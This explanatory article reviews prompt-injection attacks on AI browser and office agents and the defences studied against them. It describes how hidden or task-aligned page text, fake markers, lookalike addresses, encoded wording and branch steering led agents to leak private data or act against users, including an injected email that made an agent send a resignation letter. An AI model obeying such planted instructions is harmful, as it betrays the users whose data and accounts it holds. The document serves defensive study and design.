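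ChatGPT Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs, three for each of the 50 combinations, and Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked it in 92 of 150. The researchers ran the open-source browsers 100 times per combination. BrowserOS, one of these, leaked in 3% to 42% of runs on Reddit pages with GPT-5.4, and in 81% to 100% on Google Forms. That gap makes sense because entering personal details is normal on a form but odd in a comment. Automatically revising the injections raised the rates further, in one case from 42% to 84%.

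These rates apply once the private data is already in the agent's history and the user has moved to a hostile page, so they don't predict how often a typical user would lose data. But they show that the browser's same-origin policy gives no protection in that situation.

The benchmark also includes leaks that involve no attacker. The user asks the agent to summarise a page and write the summary in a box on that page, which also contains a frame with private content. BrowserOS copied the private content every time, but this is less surprising than it looks because it is close to what the user literally asked for. The researchers saw no leaks when the source and sink were separate pages and neither contained an injection.

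As a repair, Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard, which adds origin labels to the agent's data. It works in four steps:

1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text with the page's origin.
2. When the agent produces something new, such as a summary, SOPGuard works out which stored items went into it and gives it all their labels.
3. When the agent is about to write text $x$ on page $w_k$, SOPGuard compares the labels $O_x$ with the page's origin.
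4. If any label in $O_x$ differs from $o(w_k)$, SOPGuard pauses and asks the user.

The second step is the difficult one. For each new piece of text, SOPGuard prompts the agent's own model to list which items in the history it used. Giving the text the labels of everything in the history would be safe, but after a morning's browsing it would trigger a warning for almost every sentence the agent typed. The researchers compared the model's answers with labels from human annotators, using the Jaccard coefficient, which is 1 when two sets match and 0 when they share nothing. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI o3 scored at least 0.955 with data from up to ten origins. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored lower, but stayed above 0.9 with up to eight.

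SOPGuard reduced the violation rate in BrowserOS to zero. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer, and success rates on four benchmarks showed no statistically significant change. An attacker who knows about SOPGuard can try to mislead the model about where its text came from. In 100 sampled cases, these attacks raised the violation rate only slightly and needed many more attempts. This is still a weakness because the model that labels where text came from may itself have been hijacked.

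The zero result also depends on the user, because SOPGuard lets the text through if the user approves it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research in which people ignored security warnings and grew careless when they saw too many. An agent that often moves data between sites for legitimate reasons would trigger many warnings. Even an ordinary purchase could trigger one if the shop's catalogue and checkout have different host names.

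In other cases the origin is too broad a unit of trust. Google serves users' private documents and strangers' forms from the same host, docs.google.com, so an origin check would let an agent copy a document into an attacker's form. The check also doesn't separate a shop's product description from its reviews, so an operator who wants to treat them differently needs a smaller unit than the origin.

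### Trusting part of a page, or its author

Software can remove untrusted parts of a page before passing it to the model. This is easy with frames, because the browser records where each one came from. It is harder with reviews, which arrive from the shop's server in the same document as the product description, and nothing in the browser marks them as written by strangers. The operator could write a rule for each site, use a model to guess which parts are untrusted, or rely on the site's help. Roesner and Kohlbrenner discuss ceLLMate, a system that takes the last approach by enforcing policies that websites supply. They object that this puts the burden on web developers and fails if a policy is wrong.

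Removing reviews would stop an attack like the comment that hijacked Comet, but it would leave the third supplier's passage in place, because the supplier controls its own descriptions. It would also remove information that buyers want, such as a customer's complaint that a chair broke after six months. The assistant could receive only the star ratings, since a number from one to five cannot contain an instruction, but then it would not learn why a chair scored badly.

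Research on these finer divisions is recent. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), a paper on using web semantics to secure agents' interactions, cites two papers from July 2026. One is about masking untrusted content, and the other, Prismata, is about confining injections that cross from one site to another.

Deciding trust by author is more practical in shared folders and email than on the open web. Web pages rarely show who wrote which sentence, so a rule that accepted only known authors would exclude nearly all of them. A shared folder can record which account edited a file, and mail systems can often verify the domain that sent a message. The office assistant could therefore ignore instructions in a quotation that an outsider had edited. It would still be vulnerable to a colleague's stolen account, or to hostile text that an honest colleague had pasted from a website.

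Names are also easy to imitate. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026), which proposes a safer way to confirm an agent's actions, describes an attacker who chooses an email address that begins with the name of someone the user has mentioned. If the user asked the agent to write to Sarah, an address that starts with "sarah" looks right even when the attacker owns the domain.

### Trusting whatever fits the task

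A rule can also limit the agent's next step to actions that serve the user's request. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes such a rule in Google's browser. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action the main model proposes and can reject those that don't fit the task. It receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, so a hostile page can't give it instructions directly.

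Checking whether each action serves the user's request should catch an agent that searches the mailbox while comparing chairs. If reliable, this check would have stopped most of the demonstrated attacks on logged-in accounts and computers, because they relied on access the task did not need. The check has few drawbacks when a request is precise, but it gives little protection when the user says "deal with my mail", because almost any action in the mailbox could serve that request.

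Attackers can also make their demands fit the user's task, which *Mind the Web* (2025) calls task-aligned injection. *The Verifiable Action Card* gives examples in which the agent's visible action is what the user wanted. The agent submits the right form, but hidden fields or a different destination send the data or money to the attacker. A button labelled as saving a draft may make a transfer. A page can show the correct recipient during the check and replace it at the moment of submission. A critic given only "submit the order form" would approve the action. To catch these attacks, software must examine the data and its destination as the browser sends the request.

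Some pages deceive an agent without giving it any instruction. A fake checkout page, for example, needs no hidden text, and filling it in looks like part of the purchase. *WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers* argues that earlier work on agentic browser security considered only indirect prompt injection and missed social engineering, the web's older methods of tricking people. It proposes a threat model that includes these methods and reports that they become dangerous and reproducible when an agent acts on them.

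### Chrome's sets of origins

For each task, Chrome keeps two sets of origins, which Google calls Agent Origin Sets. The agent may read content from origins in the read-only set, and it may also click and type on those in the read-writable set. A gating function decides which origins belong in each set, and like the critic, it is not exposed to untrusted web content. If a page contains a frame from an origin outside the sets, the browser withholds the frame's content from the model. If the model proposes a new site, a version of the critic checks whether the site is relevant before Chrome opens it.

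The sets limit leaks by arithmetic. Suppose the agent may read $R$ origins and write to $W$ of them. Each writable origin can receive data from the $R-1$ others, so there are

$$W(R-1)$$

possible routes from one origin to another. With five origins, all readable and writable, there are 20. With one writable origin among the five, there are four.

Because an address can carry data out, Chrome also has a fixed rule that allows an address the model writes itself only if it is known and public. As Wang and colleagues describe it, SOPGuard checks tools that write on a page, such as those that fill in a field, so an operator using it would need a similar rule for navigation.

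If the gating function read a new page to judge its relevance, the page could manipulate it. The function instead relies mostly on the address and the task, but an attacker can register an address that sounds relevant. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that Google hasn't explained how the function determines relevance or how well it withstands malicious input. Parker gives no test results either.

The first version also simplified the design by tracking only the read-writable set, because Google wanted to see how the limits affected real tasks before tightening them. That may be why Chrome with Gemini still read frames from other origins in the Washington tests, about two months after Parker's article. Alternatively, the gating function may have classified the test frames as relevant. Google offers researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating serious breaches of these boundaries, so outside evidence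 may follow.

### The supplier example, origin by origin

For the chair comparison, the operator could set these permissions:

| Origin | Read | Click and type | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three suppliers' sites | Yes | No | They hold the prices and delivery times |
| Frames from other companies | No | No | The comparison doesn't need advertisements or chat windows |
| Search engine | Only if the user gave no addresses | Search box only | A query can itself reveal something |
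| Mailbox | No | No | The task doesn't involve mail |
| Shared folder | No | No | The assistant can return the table in the chat |
| Any other site | If the user agrees | No | A manufacturer's page may fill a gap |

When the user supplies the addresses, the assistant can read three origins and write to none, so there are no routes between origins. The hostile passage on the third supplier's site can no longer reach the mailbox. The assistant may still send data to that supplier in the address of a page it requests from the supplier's site, but the only private information it could send is what the user wrote in her request or what the assistant keeps in memory.

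Some websites won't work within these limits. If the second supplier shows delivery times only after the visitor enters a postcode, the operator has to make that supplier's site writable. This opens $1 \times (3-1) = 2$ routes, from the other two suppliers' sites to this one. Allowing them is reasonable because they carry only public prices. It would be unreasonable to make the mailbox readable at the same time, because the agent could then send the mailbox's contents through the second supplier's form.

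Outcome manipulation still works because it doesn't cross an origin boundary. The third supplier can promote its own chairs, and a reviewer on the second supplier's site can invent a defect in a rival's chairs. This text comes from pages the assistant must read, and it affects only the table the user asked for. She can limit the harm by opening the cheapest supplier's page herself before ordering.

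The case is harder when she asks the assistant to write to the supplier it recommends, because it then needs her mailbox while the suppliers' pages are still in its context. Suppose the third supplier once sent her a quotation, so its address is already in her mail. The hostile passage could direct the assistant to forward the rival quotations to that address. SOPGuard would not block this, because the assistant would both read and send the quotations in the mailbox, so their origin label would match the page it was working on. Only the instruction would have come from another site, and information-flow control can address this by blocking actions that untrusted text has influenced.

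A simpler precaution is to split the work between two sessions. In the first, the assistant compares the suppliers and the user chooses one. A new session, with access to the mailbox but not to the suppliers' sites, then writes the message. The comparison table is all that passes between them, so it should contain only numbers and the supplier names that the user typed herself.

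## Making the model resist instructions in pages

The office assistant still has to read the suppliers' pages, however tightly an operator limits its access. Four defences lower the chance that the model will obey instructions in those pages. Before the model reads a page, software removes hidden text, marks the rest as untrusted, and screens it with a classifier. The fourth defence is training, which aims to make the model ignore any instructions that still reach it.

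### Removing hidden text

Before passing a page to the model, software can work out which parts a browser would display and remove the rest. It has to do this before converting the page to plain text, because the conversion discards the styling. If styling hides the passage on the third supplier's site, this step removes it before the assistant receives the page.

This would work well against the injections researchers have found so far. About 88% of those in the Common Crawl study and its two supplements were in places visitors don't see, such as headers, code comments and elements hidden by styling. This figure somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because many agents never receive the headers.

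Websites also hide text for good reasons. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of security tokens in hidden form fields and text for screen readers. Software can keep the tokens from the model while leaving them in the page for the browser. Text for screen readers is harder to do without, because it may be the only description an agent has of what an icon button does. A supplier might also put its delivery times in a panel that opens only when a visitor clicks on it.

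A filter for the body of a page would miss hostile text that reaches the model by other routes. In August 2025, Anthropic described attacks that used the text of a web address or the title of a browser tab. The main limitation of removing hidden text, though, is that it leaves visible text in place, such as an ordinary-looking review that an attacker writes on the second supplier's site.

### Marking page text as untrusted

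The software can put markers around the page's text and tell the model to treat everything between them as information rather than instructions. When Brave tested Comet, Chaikin and Sahib found that the browser passed part of the page to the model without separating it from the user's request. Trail of Bits likewise linked the weaknesses it found in Comet to a failure to treat outside content as untrusted.

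Marking outside text seems to help, but the evidence is thin. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C cites a Microsoft finding that marking data makes injection harder. He adds that even simple tags around outside text can help, but gives no figures.

A page can imitate the markers by including a false closing marker, so that the model mistakes the text after it for a genuine instruction. The attack on OpenClaw used this kind of imitation. Developers can make such imitation harder by choosing a new random marker for each page and deleting any copies of it from the text. Even then, the model may follow an instruction it has correctly identified as part of the page.

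Text can also lose its marking as the agent works. If the agent summarises a supplier's page, the summary may repeat a hostile instruction from the page while looking like the agent's own work. To address this, Zhang and colleagues flag every tool that can return outside content, including email and calendar tools. They then check the raw content and ignore any summary added by a model, since the attacker may have influenced it.

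### Screening pages with a classifier

A classifier estimates whether each page contains an attack. The crudest version is a list of forbidden phrases, which David C warns against because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways. Google still uses such patterns as a stopgap because they let it block a specific new attack faster than it can retrain a model, according to Gavish (2026) in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*.

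A trained classifier can recognise wording that is not on any list. BrowseSafe, published in November 2025 by researchers at Purdue University and Perplexity, is both a classifier of this kind and a wider design for using one. The researchers also built a benchmark, because earlier tests used short, simple passages that looked little like real web pages. They studied 100,000 anonymised tool outputs from a browsing agent with millions of users, then created 14,719 test pages in four steps:

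1. They took text from real websites and anonymised it.
2. They wrapped the text in HTML, using eight templates that imitate different styles of website.
3. They added distractors, which are harmless elements that resemble attacks, such as code comments and hidden form fields.
4. On the hostile pages, they either put an attack in a hidden element or had a language model rewrite a visible passage to include it.

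The rewritten passages matched the subject and style of the page, and many attacks named a web domain that closely resembled the real site's. The researchers trained their classifier from the open model Qwen3-30B on 11,039 pages and kept another 3,680 for testing, half of which were hostile.

They compared the result with models built for safety screening and with general models prompted to do the same job. The table shows the best setting for each by F1 score.

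| Detector | Hostile pages caught | Alarms that were correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe | 84.1% | 97.8% | 0.904 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.1% | 93.5% | 0.863 |
| GPT-5 | 79.2% | 93.0% | 0.855 |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.6% | 94.9% | 0.854 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.6% | 76.0% | 0.810 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B (OpenAI) | 66.4% | 99.4% | 0.796 |
| PromptGuard-2, 86M (Meta) | 22.1% | 98.3% | 0.360 |

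BrowseSafe took less than a second per page. Sonnet 4.5 took 23 to 36 seconds, which is too long for an agent that may open dozens of pages in one task. At this setting, Sonnet also refused to classify 669 pages, and the researchers counted each refusal as an alarm. PromptGuard-2 was the fastest but missed nearly four in five attacks.

The comparison favours BrowseSafe because it was the only model trained on pages from the same generator. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most of the other models would match or beat it after the same training.

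### What weakened the detectors

Visible attacks were the hardest to catch. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hostile pages caught and the share of harmless pages passed, was about 92% across all detectors for attacks in hidden form fields and about 75% for attacks in rewritten paragraphs. BrowseSafe did better than average, but its scores imply that it missed about a quarter of the rewritten paragraphs. Removing hidden text and screening with a classifier are therefore both weak against visible attacks, so using both protects less than their separate results suggest.

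Distractors also made the detectors less accurate. Average balanced accuracy was about 90% on pages with no distractors, though there were only 44 of these, and about 81% on pages with three. Having more than three made little further difference. Accuracy also dropped from about 85% for blunt commands to 75% for attacks phrased as routine business, and attacks in languages other than English were the hardest type to detect.

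To test how well BrowseSafe handles unfamiliar cases, the researchers retrained it several times, leaving out one kind of example each time. Its F1 score rose slightly to 0.935 on unfamiliar websites, but fell to 0.863 on unfamiliar types of attack and to 0.788 on attacks in parts of the page where its training data had none. The last result matters most in practice, because attackers can choose where on the page to put their instructions.

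Outside testers had more success. *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps* (Underhill, 2026) reported that the security company Lasso got 36% of its attempts past BrowseSafe within hours, partly by encoding the text. Lasso has a commercial interest in showing that a free tool falls short, but the higher success rate is plausible because its testers could tailor their attacks to BrowseSafe.

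Neither test provides much evidence about outcome manipulation, because nearly all the attacks in the benchmark amount to attempts to send data somewhere. A supplier's request to rank its chairs first doesn't send any data, and a classifier that flagged every such request would also have to flag a lot of ordinary advertising.

### Why false alarms matter so much

In the BrowseSafe test, 97.8% of alarms were correct, but half of the pages were hostile. On the open web, almost every page is harmless, so even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. If a share $b$ of pages is hostile, and a classifier flags a share $r$ of the hostile pages and a share $f$ of the harmless ones, the chance that an alarm is correct is

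$$\frac{r\,b}{r\,b+f\,(1-b)}.$$

BrowseSafe catches 84.1% of hostile pages, and Zhang and colleagues say they set the classifier to flag 1% of harmless ones. If 8 pages in a million are hostile, as in Common Crawl, it would flag about 7 of them along with 10,000 harmless pages, so about one alarm in 1,500 would be correct. BrowseSafe's published scores imply that the false-alarm rate was closer to 1.7%, which would lower the share of correct alarms to one in 2,500.

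At a 1% false-alarm rate, an agent that reads 1,000 pages a day would produce ten false alarms a day and a correct one about every five months. Reviewers would soon stop taking the alarms seriously. For half of the alarms to be correct, the classifier could flag only about 7 harmless pages per million. By the rule of $3/n$, confirming such a low rate would take about 450,000 harmless test pages with no false alarms, but the BrowseSafe test had fewer than 2,000.

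Alarms are more often correct where attackers concentrate. If one page in ten is hostile, as in the invented example of a targeted search, about 90% of alarms at the 1% setting would be correct. An operator could therefore use a stricter setting for search results and forum threads than for the price lists that the agent checks every morning.

BrowseSafe may raise more false alarms on long pages, because it divides them into chunks and flags the whole page if any chunk looks hostile. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless chunks and the errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 5% of harmless pages with five chunks. Zhang and colleagues suggest sending borderline cases to a slower reasoning model, which would help if the two models make different mistakes.

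The effect of a false alarm depends on what the agent does next. BrowseSafe withholds the page and tells the model that it blocked something, without describing the attack. If it wrongly flagged the second supplier's page, the assistant would have no price for that supplier. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a milder response. When Anthropic's detectors, called probes, raise an alarm, Claude receives a warning to treat the content with suspicion and, if necessary, check with the user. The assistant could still read the price, but its safety would again depend on the model's judgement.

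A classifier can also miss newer attacks. The best probes Anthropic had in November 2025 reduced the success rate of a newer, stronger set of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 only from 17.6% to 16.7%. Anthropic has since retrained its probes on more types of attack. According to Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*, the company also screens pages, emails and files before its Gemini model plans its next step, but it adds fixed rules on outgoing links because no detector catches every attempt.

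### Training the model against an automated attacker

In adversarial training, developers expose a model to attacks and reward it for carrying on with the user's task. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it had placed injections in simulated web pages and rewarded Claude for recognising them and refusing to comply, even when they sounded urgent or official. How well the training works depends on the attacks used, so developers need a steady supply of new ones.

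OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published on 22 December, explains how the company automated that search. It trained a language model to attack the agent in Atlas, using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens those that succeed. The attacking model works in a loop:

1. It writes a candidate injection and sends it to a simulator.
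2. The simulator runs the Atlas agent as if it had met that injection, and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacking model uses the record to revise the injection, and repeats the process several times.
4. It then commits to a final version, and the result feeds back into its training.

OpenAI chose reinforcement learning because a serious attack may take many steps, and whether it worked becomes clear only at the end. Most earlier automated attacks aimed for something simple, such as a particular phrase in the output or one wrong tool call. OpenAI says its system could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and that it found attack strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports.

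In OpenAI's one published example, the attacking model planted an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter.

OpenAI then trained the agent against the attacks that still worked and released the new version to all Atlas users. It also used the records to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions in the model's context. When OpenAI detects a new technique in real use, it can have the attacking model imitate the technique and look for variations.

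OpenAI expects to stay ahead of outside attackers because it has more computing power and can read the agent's private reasoning. This advantage is limited because an attacker needs only one approach that OpenAI's search missed. Guardio, for instance, used the Comet browser's commentary to refine its phishing page against it. OpenAI also didn't publish success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped. Twenty days after the update, Zenity reported two successful attacks on Atlas, although it may have begun testing on the older version.

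Anthropic now keeps a library of attacks from automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use. It adds any attack that works against a current model and uses it to help train later models and safeguards. Google follows a similar process for Gemini in Workspace, its office software. Gavish describes a catalogue of attacks from staff, automated tools, paid outside researchers and public reports. Google generates variations on each attack, trains on some and holds back others for testing. It then runs simulated attacks on products such as Gmail with and without each new defence. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes thousands of simulated websites that the company built so that Chrome's browsing agent can act freely without affecting real ones.

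Training shouldn't teach a model to ignore every instruction on a page, because many are legitimate. If the second supplier's site asks visitors to enter a postcode to see delivery times, the assistant should enter one. The model has to judge which instructions serve the user's task, so training doesn't rule out task-aligned injection. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) observes that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, as does the fake licence fee that Zscaler found.

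### Whether developers can ever remove the weakness

David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that attacks on databases are, because a language model only predicts the next token, or piece of text, from all the text so far. Marking, classifiers and training are attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data that the model itself lacks.

David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its special privileges on the attacker's behalf. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but he thinks that with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it does. If an organisation can't accept the remaining risk, he suggests that the task may not be a good use for a language model.

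OpenAI also doubts that anyone will fully solve the problem, which it compares to scams and social engineering on the web. It says the nature of the problem makes firm guarantees difficult. The Decoder called this comparison misleading. One important difference is that a con artist has to deceive different people one at a time, while an injection that works on one copy of a model may work on every other copy.

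David C's argument explains why nobody can promise that an attack will fail, but it doesn't set a lower limit on how often attacks succeed. Developers reply that layered defences can make success rare and expensive enough to deter most attackers. Recent results give this some support. Anthropic reports that no attack in its current test succeeded against Claude Opus 5 with both its probes and a check on each action. The Decoder covered a similar result under the hopeful headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. However, these are the developer's own tests, and they can include only attacks that somebody has already thought of.

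Combining defenses also protects less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. If a classifier misses 16% of attacks and the model alone follows 4%, only about 0.6% would get past both, provided the two fail independently. But an instruction that reads like a normal part of the task is more likely both to get past the classifier and to make the model comply, so the true figure could be several times higher.

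Whether the remaining risk deters an attacker depends on what success is worth. Suppose $N$ agents read a hostile page, each obeys it with probability $p$, and each success earns the attacker $V$. The attack pays if

$$N\,p\,V > C,$$

where $C$ is the cost of preparing it. With a $3 licence fee and 10,000 agents, reducing $p$ from 1% to 0.1% reduces the expected income from $300 to $30, which may not be worth the trouble. This is the strongest case for the developers' view, and it covers most attacks that aim for small sums from many victims.

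Model resistance is a much weaker defence against a targeted attack. A competitor who wants the rival quotations in one company's mailbox needs only one success and can keep trying. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% with a hundred. Newer models do better, but the mailbox is just as valuable to an attacker. OpenAI advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts whenever a task doesn't need them.

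## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do, and recovering

An operator whose agent reads enough of the web should assume that some page will eventually get past the model's defences. How much the attacker gains depends on the agent's permissions at that moment. The operator can set these permissions in advance, and limits enforced outside the model still apply even if a page fools the model.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) proposes judging an agent by the most serious result it could produce before something independent, such as a person or a fixed rule, has to decide again. If the office assistant can both read the mailbox and send mail freely, the most serious result is that a stranger gets every rival quotation.

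### The rule of two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that users can stay safe only by never giving one agent all three of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. He distrusts filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because that rate is too low for web security. Vendors had promptly fixed almost all the attacks he had collected, usually by blocking the agent's way to send data out. No vendor can do that for users who combine tools from several makers.

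Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this warning into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties, the agent should run only under supervision, which means a person's approval or another reliable check. Property C is broader than Willison's third item, so Meta's rule also covers sabotage that sends no data out.

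A hostile passage can influence the model for as long as it stays in the context, and starting a new session removes it. Meta also allows a one-way switch within a session, where the agent can browse freely at first but loses its ability to communicate when it opens internal systems. The operator must close every outlet at that point, including images in the agent's replies, because the context still contains whatever the agent read.

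The rule is meant to prevent only the worst consequences. An agent with properties A and B can still give its user a false answer based on a hostile page, and Meta says the rule does not cover such misinformation.

### What each restriction costs

The simplest way to remove property B is to use a browser profile with no saved logins. Meta's example is a research assistant that can visit any address and fill in forms, but runs in a sandbox without session data and has little information beyond the user's request. With this setup, the attacks on Comet that ended in Gmail would not have reached a logged-in mailbox. The drawback is that the agent sees list prices instead of the company's negotiated ones and cannot use sites that require an account. If the user logs in once for convenience, the protection ends until she clears the profile. Even with a clean profile, anything she typed in her request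 can still leak.

A disposable machine extends the same protection to files and programs. The operator creates a virtual machine for each task, puts no keys or private documents on it, and deletes it afterwards. Malware that the agent runs there has little to steal and is deleted with the machine. OpenAI warns that the software running an agent does not necessarily provide such isolation, so a buyer should check. Each new machine takes time to start, and the agent loses its notes between tasks. The operator must also keep the machine off the office network, where internal servers may give access to any computer that connects.

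For tasks that need a password or key, OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials that work only for one task and one resource, with a separate service keeping long-lived secrets out of the model's context. A hijacked agent can still misuse a short-lived credential while the task runs, but a stolen copy soon stops working.

Limits on outgoing connections matter most for an agent with a shell, which could otherwise bypass the restrictions on its other tools. A proxy, a server that all the agent's traffic must pass through, can refuse every destination the task does not need. This hampers open-ended research, and the agent can still leak data through a permitted site where visitors can post, as happened with Reddit in Brave's attack on Comet. For a travel assistant, Meta suggests allowing the agent to open only addresses that trusted sources returned, never ones it composed itself, so that it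 cannot write private data into an address. The sources must be trustworthy, because a hostile page could offer one link per letter and have the agent spell out a secret by opening the matching links in order.

The operator can also use two models, one that reads the pages and one that has the tools. The first passes the second only fixed fields, such as a price. Information that does not fit the fields, such as a note that delivery excludes assembly, is lost. Adding a free-text field would preserve the note, but it would also let an attacker send instructions to the model with the tools.

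### When confirmation fails

When a task needs all three properties, a person has to approve the risky steps. Approval works best for rare actions that are hard to undo, such as a payment or a message to an outsider. OpenAI advises showing the reviewer the proposed effect, the resource it affects and the destination. A user can judge a request like "Send three quotations to this address" more easily than "Use Mail?", which looks the same for every message. The software should build the description from the actual request, because a hijacked model could describe its action misleadingly.

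Frequent approval requests make people careless. Meta says its rule can fail when a user blindly confirms a warning. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, by Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), likewise warns that human reviewers become habituated. Neither source measures how often people approve requests without reading them.

Even an attentive user can approve the wrong thing, such as a mailbox search that looks routine. The request for approval can also come too late. If the agent has already read private mail, refusing to let it send a message does not undo that, and the contents may leak another way. Meta concedes that asking a person may be disruptive or ineffective when an agent works in the background.

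Some products now let a model approve actions instead of asking the user. Willison noted in 2026 that this "auto mode" had become the default in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It interrupts the user much less, but the approving model can make mistakes too. OpenAI's guide says that an advisory check like this should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically.

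### CaMeL, the forerunner

Two designs from 2026 try to keep the agent useful while relying less on the user's attention. Both build on the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. In this pattern, a privileged model plans the work without ever reading untrusted text. A quarantined model, which cannot act, reads that text and returns results that the privileged model handles as named variables, such as "price 1", without seeing their contents.

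CaMeL (Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) added a way to enforce this separation. The privileged model writes a complete program from the user's request before the agent observes anything (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, 2026). An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program and enforces limits on access to data.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to send an order to the address on a quotation. The program contains one sending step, and nothing in the quotation can add another, but the quotation could still supply a false address. CaMeL therefore needs its second protection, a policy on which data may go where.

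The earlier tests of CaMeL used tools such as "send email", whose names make their effects clear. A click has no such fixed effect, since it might open a product page or place an order. To adapt CaMeL to agents that operate a screen, Foerster and colleagues had the planner anticipate what might appear and write a branch for each case. The average plan grew from about 5 tool calls and 4 branches in the earlier tests to about 41 tool calls and 40 branches.

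On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, this design retained up to 57% of the performance of a strong unprotected agent. That result counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. With one attempt, the figure was 28%.

Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's data policies, which are hard to write for clicks, and found an attack they call branch steering. A planner usually includes a branch for closing cookie notices. An advertiser can draw a banner that looks like a cookie notice, and the agent then clicks through to the advertiser's site while still following its plan.

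In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) found that branch steering attacks succeeded in 89.5% of cases against a plain dual-LLM agent and 94.4% against an ordinary agent, so planning first gave almost no protection. Their own design, COBRA, also fixes the destinations, tools and values that each branch may use, and proxies check every outgoing request and tool call. COBRA reduced the attack success rate to 0% and kept 97% of the plain dual-LLM agent's performance on harmless tasks. But the benchmark counts an attack only if the harmful action violates the limits in force, so a false price within those limits would not count.

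### Writing the program before reading the page

Piet and colleagues avoid the problem of ambiguous clicks by replacing them with named functions. Their compile-and-execute design works in four steps:

1. The website or a developer provides functions such as "search products" or "get reviews", and documents what each one accepts, returns and changes.
2. A compiler, which is itself a language-model agent, writes a program from the user's request and this documentation. It may test the program on invented data but sees no live content.
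3. An interpreter runs the finished program and refuses to execute any code created along the way.
4. Where the program needs to interpret prose, it calls a quarantined model, which has no tools and must return a value of a declared type, such as a number.

Page content can change the program's values and which of its branches run, but it cannot add an action. If the program for comparing chairs contains no mail function, text on a supplier's site cannot make it search the mailbox.

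This guarantee holds only if the functions are safe. If a model writes them while exploring the live site, a malicious review could make it add a hidden action to "get reviews", and every later task that used the function would also run that action. Piet and colleagues therefore want people to write these functions by hand or validate them before use, and they acknowledge that validating them across many changing sites is an open problem.

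To estimate how many tasks would fit the design, six annotators examined 860 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites. They judged that 699 (81%) needed only ordinary code, that the other 161 also needed a quarantined model, and that none needed a new plan midway. The researchers ran no agent, so these are judgements of feasibility. They also assumed that every site had a complete set of functions, but the existing interface of WebArena's forum supports only 33% of its 129 tasks. Reading tasks needed a model more often than the average task, with 21 of the 23 on Wikipedia needing one to interpret text.

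The main drawback of this design is that the agent can't improvise. If the user types "furnture", the program may search for exactly that and find nothing, whereas an ordinary agent would notice and try again. The design also can't carry out "read my emails and complete all the action items", because the steps depend on the emails' contents. For the office assistant, the biggest obstacle is that a small chair supplier probably offers no suitable functions, and writing them for a single comparison would take longer than reading the site.

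If the software hands the task to an ordinary agent when a program fails, an attacker could cause a failure on purpose to trigger the handoff. Piet and colleagues propose three safer responses. The program can stop and report the error, the compiler can try again using only an error code and the user's clarification, or, with the user's explicit consent, an ordinary agent can take over with reduced permissions, such as read-only access.

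### Tracking where information came from

*SPIDES*, published by Zverev, Kim and colleagues in October 2026, describes a system that lets the agent choose its steps as it goes. The system uses information-flow control to block actions that untrusted data has influenced. The user lists the sites whose operators she trusts, and those operators label the elements of their pages. In each label, $I$ records whether the operator vouches for the content, and $R$ lists who may receive it. SPIDES treats everything on other sites as untrusted and public.

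The agent's context has a label of its own, $(I_{\text{ctx}},R_{\text{ctx}})$, which starts as trusted and public. SPIDES hides page content behind a variable if

$$\left(I_{\text{ctx}}=\text{Trusted}\ \text{and}\ I=\text{Untrusted}\right)\quad\text{or}\quad R_{\text{ctx}}\not\subseteq R.$$

At the start of a task, this defense hides all untrusted and confidential text from the agent. The agent can pass a variable's hidden value to a quarantined model, which stores its answer in another variable. The agent can also read the value itself, but the value's restrictions then apply to its context for the rest of the task.

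Before each action, SPIDES checks the labels of the context and of any variables the action uses:

| Action | When SPIDES allows it without asking |
|---|---|
| Reading the current page | Always |
| Clicking, navigating or submitting on a trusted site | If no untrusted data could have influenced it |
| The same actions on an untrusted site, or filling in a field on any site | If no untrusted data could have influenced it, or if the site may receive the data |
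| Running code in the browser | Never |

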